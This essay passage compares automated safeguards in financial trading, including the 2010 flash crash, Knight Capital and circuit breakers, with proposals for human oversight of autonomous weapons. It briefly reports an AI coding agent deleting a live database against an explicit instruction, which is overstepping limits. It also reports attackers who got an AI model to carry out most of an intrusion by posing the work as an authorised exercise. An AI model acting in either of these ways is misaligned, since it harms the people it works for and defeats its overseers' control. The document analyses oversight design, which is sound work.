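Recording how strikes turned out, as Feldstein proposes, is one way to supervise a machine without a person checking each decision. Financial exchanges have relied on such controls for longer than armed forces have, because their computers trade within thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Failures at exchanges are also easier to study, because exchanges record every order.

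### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its timeline in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trades.

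The fund had limited how fast its program could sell by setting sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, partly because fast-trading firms were also selling hurriedly, so the limit let the program sell faster as trading became more frantic.

By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange that trades E-minis, testified to the Senate that the price had just dropped by more than 1% in about half a second. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds without human approval. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level.

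Share trading had no such pause. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The stock market had a market-wide halt, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered that halt, because it applied only until 2:30, two minutes before the fund began selling.

It's hard to prove that the five-second pause ended the fall, because a pause that begins only after an extreme drop will often come just before a recovery anyway. The better evidence is that shares kept falling after the E-mini stopped, although they had closely tracked it until then. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed this out. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that fast traders worsened the crash but did not cause it, and recommend more use of short automatic pauses.

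### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had started installing new software on its order router five days earlier, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old program, Power Peg, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. Power Peg originally stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't retest the program.

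At 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but staff generally didn't read emails of this type. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. The 212 customer orders it processed led to more than four million trades.

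Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg as well. Knight also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

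Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading within about a second, without anyone needing to understand the fault first. If a person had disconnected the router after one minute, the positions would already have reached about $150 million. Because the account also held positions from other sources, the block might have been triggered by a false alarm and interrupted ordinary trading.

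The SEC had required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind since 2011. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

### Trading halts and whether they work

Within two weeks of the flash crash, American exchanges proposed five-minute pauses for individual shares. They later replaced these with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. They also revised the market-wide halts, so that a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

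Exchanges have struggled to choose these numbers. The first rule, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. The Dow rose so much that by October 1997 the newer trigger of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%, which had happened on 11 days since 1945. Trading halted twice on one day that month, and the second halt closed the market early. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, which proved too high in 2010. A commander who limits a weapon to a fixed number of shots may have the same trouble as the pace of fighting changes.

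The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the halts stopped trading on time in all 9,000-plus securities and appeared to calm the market. The E-mini's exchange halted its contracts manually, about a minute late, and about 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in that time. The group consisted of exchanges and trading firms, so they were largely judging their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices became more volatile immediately after trading reopened but that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

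Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to trigger it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020, but the WFE, an association of exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts. The Working Group rejects the magnet effect partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed, but that is weak evidence about why people sold before the halt. There were only four halts, all within ten days of one crisis and one of them a second after the market opened, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

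### Warnings that people can click through

According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, British rules require firms that trade by computer to have a kill switch that immediately cancels all unexecuted orders. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found adequate pre-trade checks at all ten firms it examined for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). At many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own server. Some firms had not clearly established who was responsible for the limits.

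The bank Citigroup had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks. The Bank of England concluded that the pop-up had limited value as a control because traders could easily click through it.

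Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program meant to sell it gradually over the rest of the day, and the trader cancelled after $1.4 billion, less than 1% of that amount, had been sold. The slow release seems to have limited the damage more than the warnings did, because it gave him time to notice the error. But the FCA, in a notice quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, criticised the lack of a hard block on the whole order, which would have prevented any of these sales.

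### A cap of three engagements

A weapon can also have a hard limit on how many targets it engages before a person must renew its permission. Suppose an air-defence launcher carries 16 missiles and automatically fires one at each target. A software fault makes it classify friendly aircraft as enemy missiles just as a squadron returns to base, with one aircraft passing every 20 seconds. The crew take four minutes to find the fault, and every shot hits. The launcher would shoot down about 12 aircraft in that time without a limit, but a limit of three would stop it after the third unless a person renewed its permission.

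The cap also matters in a real attack. Suppose eight enemy missiles arrive five seconds apart, the crew needs eight seconds to renew permission to fire, and any missile that arrives while the launcher is waiting for that permission gets through.

| Situation | No cap | Cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found after four minutes | 12 friendly aircraft lost | 3 lost |
| Fault never found | 16 lost, when the missiles run out | 3 lost |
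| Crew renew once before finding the fault | 12 lost | 6 lost |
| Real attack by eight missiles | None get through | 2 get through |

If each aircraft carries two people, the cap saves 18 lives when the crew find the fault after four minutes and have not renewed permission. If each enemy missile that gets through kills 30 people, the cap leads to 60 deaths in the attack. The cap would then save lives overall only if such faults were more than about three times as common as such attacks. Requesting renewal after the launcher's first shot instead of its third could reduce the deaths in an attack. The crew would then have 15 seconds before the fourth missile arrived, but less evidence about whether the first shot was a mistake.

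The cap limits the worst loss to three aircraft only if nobody renews permission by reflex. The limit is also per launcher, so ten launchers with the same fault could destroy 30 aircraft. A shared cap would prevent this, but the launchers would have to communicate, and an enemy could jam them. A cap also can't stop the first mistake, so it would not have saved either of the friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003, which were lost in separate engagements days apart.

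A cap on the rate of fire gives people time to notice a problem, as Citigroup's slow selling did, and shortens the queue for any reviewer. But it fails against a large attack that arrives all at once. The cap also has to be a fixed number of shots per minute, because if a launcher could fire at a set share of the objects it detected, an enemy could make it fire faster by releasing decoys, much as rising volume sped up the mutual fund's program.

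### Oktenli's proposal

The hold that Oktenli proposed in his June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute ends with the machine aborting unless a person has given permission, unlike a trading pause, which ends with trading resuming. This prevents an irreversible act from going ahead merely because a supervisor was slow. However, it can delay action by up to the full length of the hold, which matters most when the target can move.

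A hold can help even if nobody reviews the decision, because the machine keeps collecting data and may correct itself, as the Patriot tracking the Tornado probably would have. But a hold does little if the evidence doesn't change, as with an outdated map, or if a tired officer approves everything just before the time runs out.

Oktenli also wants a mechanism outside the AI system to enforce permission, preferably with hardware that the AI doesn't control. His example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. The attackers told an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and so got it to carry out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. The same deception can defeat a safeguard inside the model, but not a separate device that checks only the time, the location, the number of shots and the authorisation code.

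Trading firms already use a simple version of this in servers that block bad orders, so the idea is practical. It would also suit an army that buys AI it can't inspect, because the device controls whether the AI may act, regardless of how it reasons. However, an enemy could send the device a false location or steal a code. The article sets out requirements but reports no tests, so it is unclear how often such a device would wrongly block a weapon in battle.

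#### When doing nothing is the fatal error

The hold is poorly suited to missile defence, because the ship may be lost if its gun aborts. An enemy could also try to stop the gun from firing by jamming the link that carries the permission.

A captain can give permission to fire in advance by storing a grant of authority in the ship's own hardware before entering the strait. The gun then already has permission when the missile appears, and jamming can't remove it. Under this reading of Oktenli's rule, the gun stops firing autonomously only when the grant expires or an object falls outside the grant's limits. But the captain has then decided in advance what the gun should do if the crew are silent, and the hold was supposed to leave that decision until later.

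Armed forces could instead use different defaults for defence and attack. If no operator responds, a gun would fire at a fast object about to hit its ship, while a loitering munition would break off. But almost any shot can be described as defensive. The crews that shot down the Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 believed they were defending themselves, and a strike on a launcher a hundred miles away could also be called defensive because it might prevent an attack.

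A workable rule would have to depend on measurements, not on what the commander calls the operation. For instance, without a response, the system could fire only on an object within a mile that is closing at missile speed, and abort in all other cases. Friendly aircraft that met those conditions would still be at risk, so the default would need to change when many were nearby.

### Approval scaled to what is at stake

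Oktenli would require a person's approval only where an action risks irreversible harm, such as a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. This saves people's attention for the decisions that most need it, without delaying the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme for software security, which considers how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much time is available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an enemy can manipulate the inputs.

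Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these controls. He cites a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a stored copy. Few uses of a weapon can be undone, and Ghanem acknowledges that physical systems need separate treatment. Among military actions, the scheme probably suits surveillance, movement and some jamming best.

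Someone also has to judge the stakes correctly beforehand. A rule requiring extra approval near schools would not have applied to the school in Minab if the software had relied on the database that labelled it a military site. Oktenli proposes that the machine consult a person when trust in its inputs drops, but an old label recorded with high confidence may not lower that trust.

### Reviewing plans, samples and new releases

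A person can also review a whole plan instead of its separate steps. Oktenli argues that harm often lies in the sequence. The robots that each closed one road out of a village are an example. Approving 40 steps at 20 seconds each takes more than 13 minutes. Reading the whole plan for five minutes is faster and gives the reviewer a chance to notice that no road stays open. If the review finishes before the operation begins, it does not slow the operation. The review fails when the machine has to change the plan, so the approval needs to specify which changes require a new approval.

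Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards causes no delay either. It can't undo a strike, but it can reveal a fault before the machine repeats it many times. The sample has to be large to catch rare errors. If 1% of a program's decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one error, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. Auditors must also be able to establish what the target was, which is difficult after a strike has destroyed it.

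Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many decisions, sampling within firm limits will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one. This is plausible because an auditor with 300 cases can give each one proper attention. But finding errors isn't enough. According to the officers, the Israeli military approved Lavender's list even though a sample had revealed many errors. A commander should therefore decide before the audit what error rate would stop the program.

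Testing a program before its release means the delay comes when nobody is under attack. The FCA found that firms introduced new trading programs slowly, starting with small trades that staff examined closely. An army could similarly use a new targeting program for surveillance before letting it direct weapons. Some trading firms' simulations were too simple, however, and an army also faces enemies who try to create conditions its testers never imagined.

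Knight had also released its software in stages, but that didn't reveal the fault. Only a particular type of order could activate the old program, and the orders that set it off in the market arrived only on 1 August. A staged release is useful only if each stage exercises the parts that could fail. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the servers, which would have taken perhaps a few minutes, could have prevented the whole episode.

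### When a machine checks another machine

Software can check every decision at full speed, but it may make the same mistakes as the program it checks. Two AI models trained on similar data can overlook the same kind of error, even if they come from different companies. Ghanem therefore proposes comparing how often a checker misses errors made by the program it checks with how often it misses errors from other sources.

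Suppose a program is wrong in 2% of cases and a checker misses 10% of errors that testers plant. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of decisions will be errors that the checker misses. If the checker misses half of the program's own errors, the figure is 1%. Testing the checker only on planted errors would not reveal this higher rate.

Simple checks are less likely to share an AI program's errors. A counter that stops a launcher after three engagements doesn't depend on how the launcher identifies aircraft, so a misleading radar track can't make it allow a fourth. For the same reason, it can't detect whether any of the first three was a mistake.
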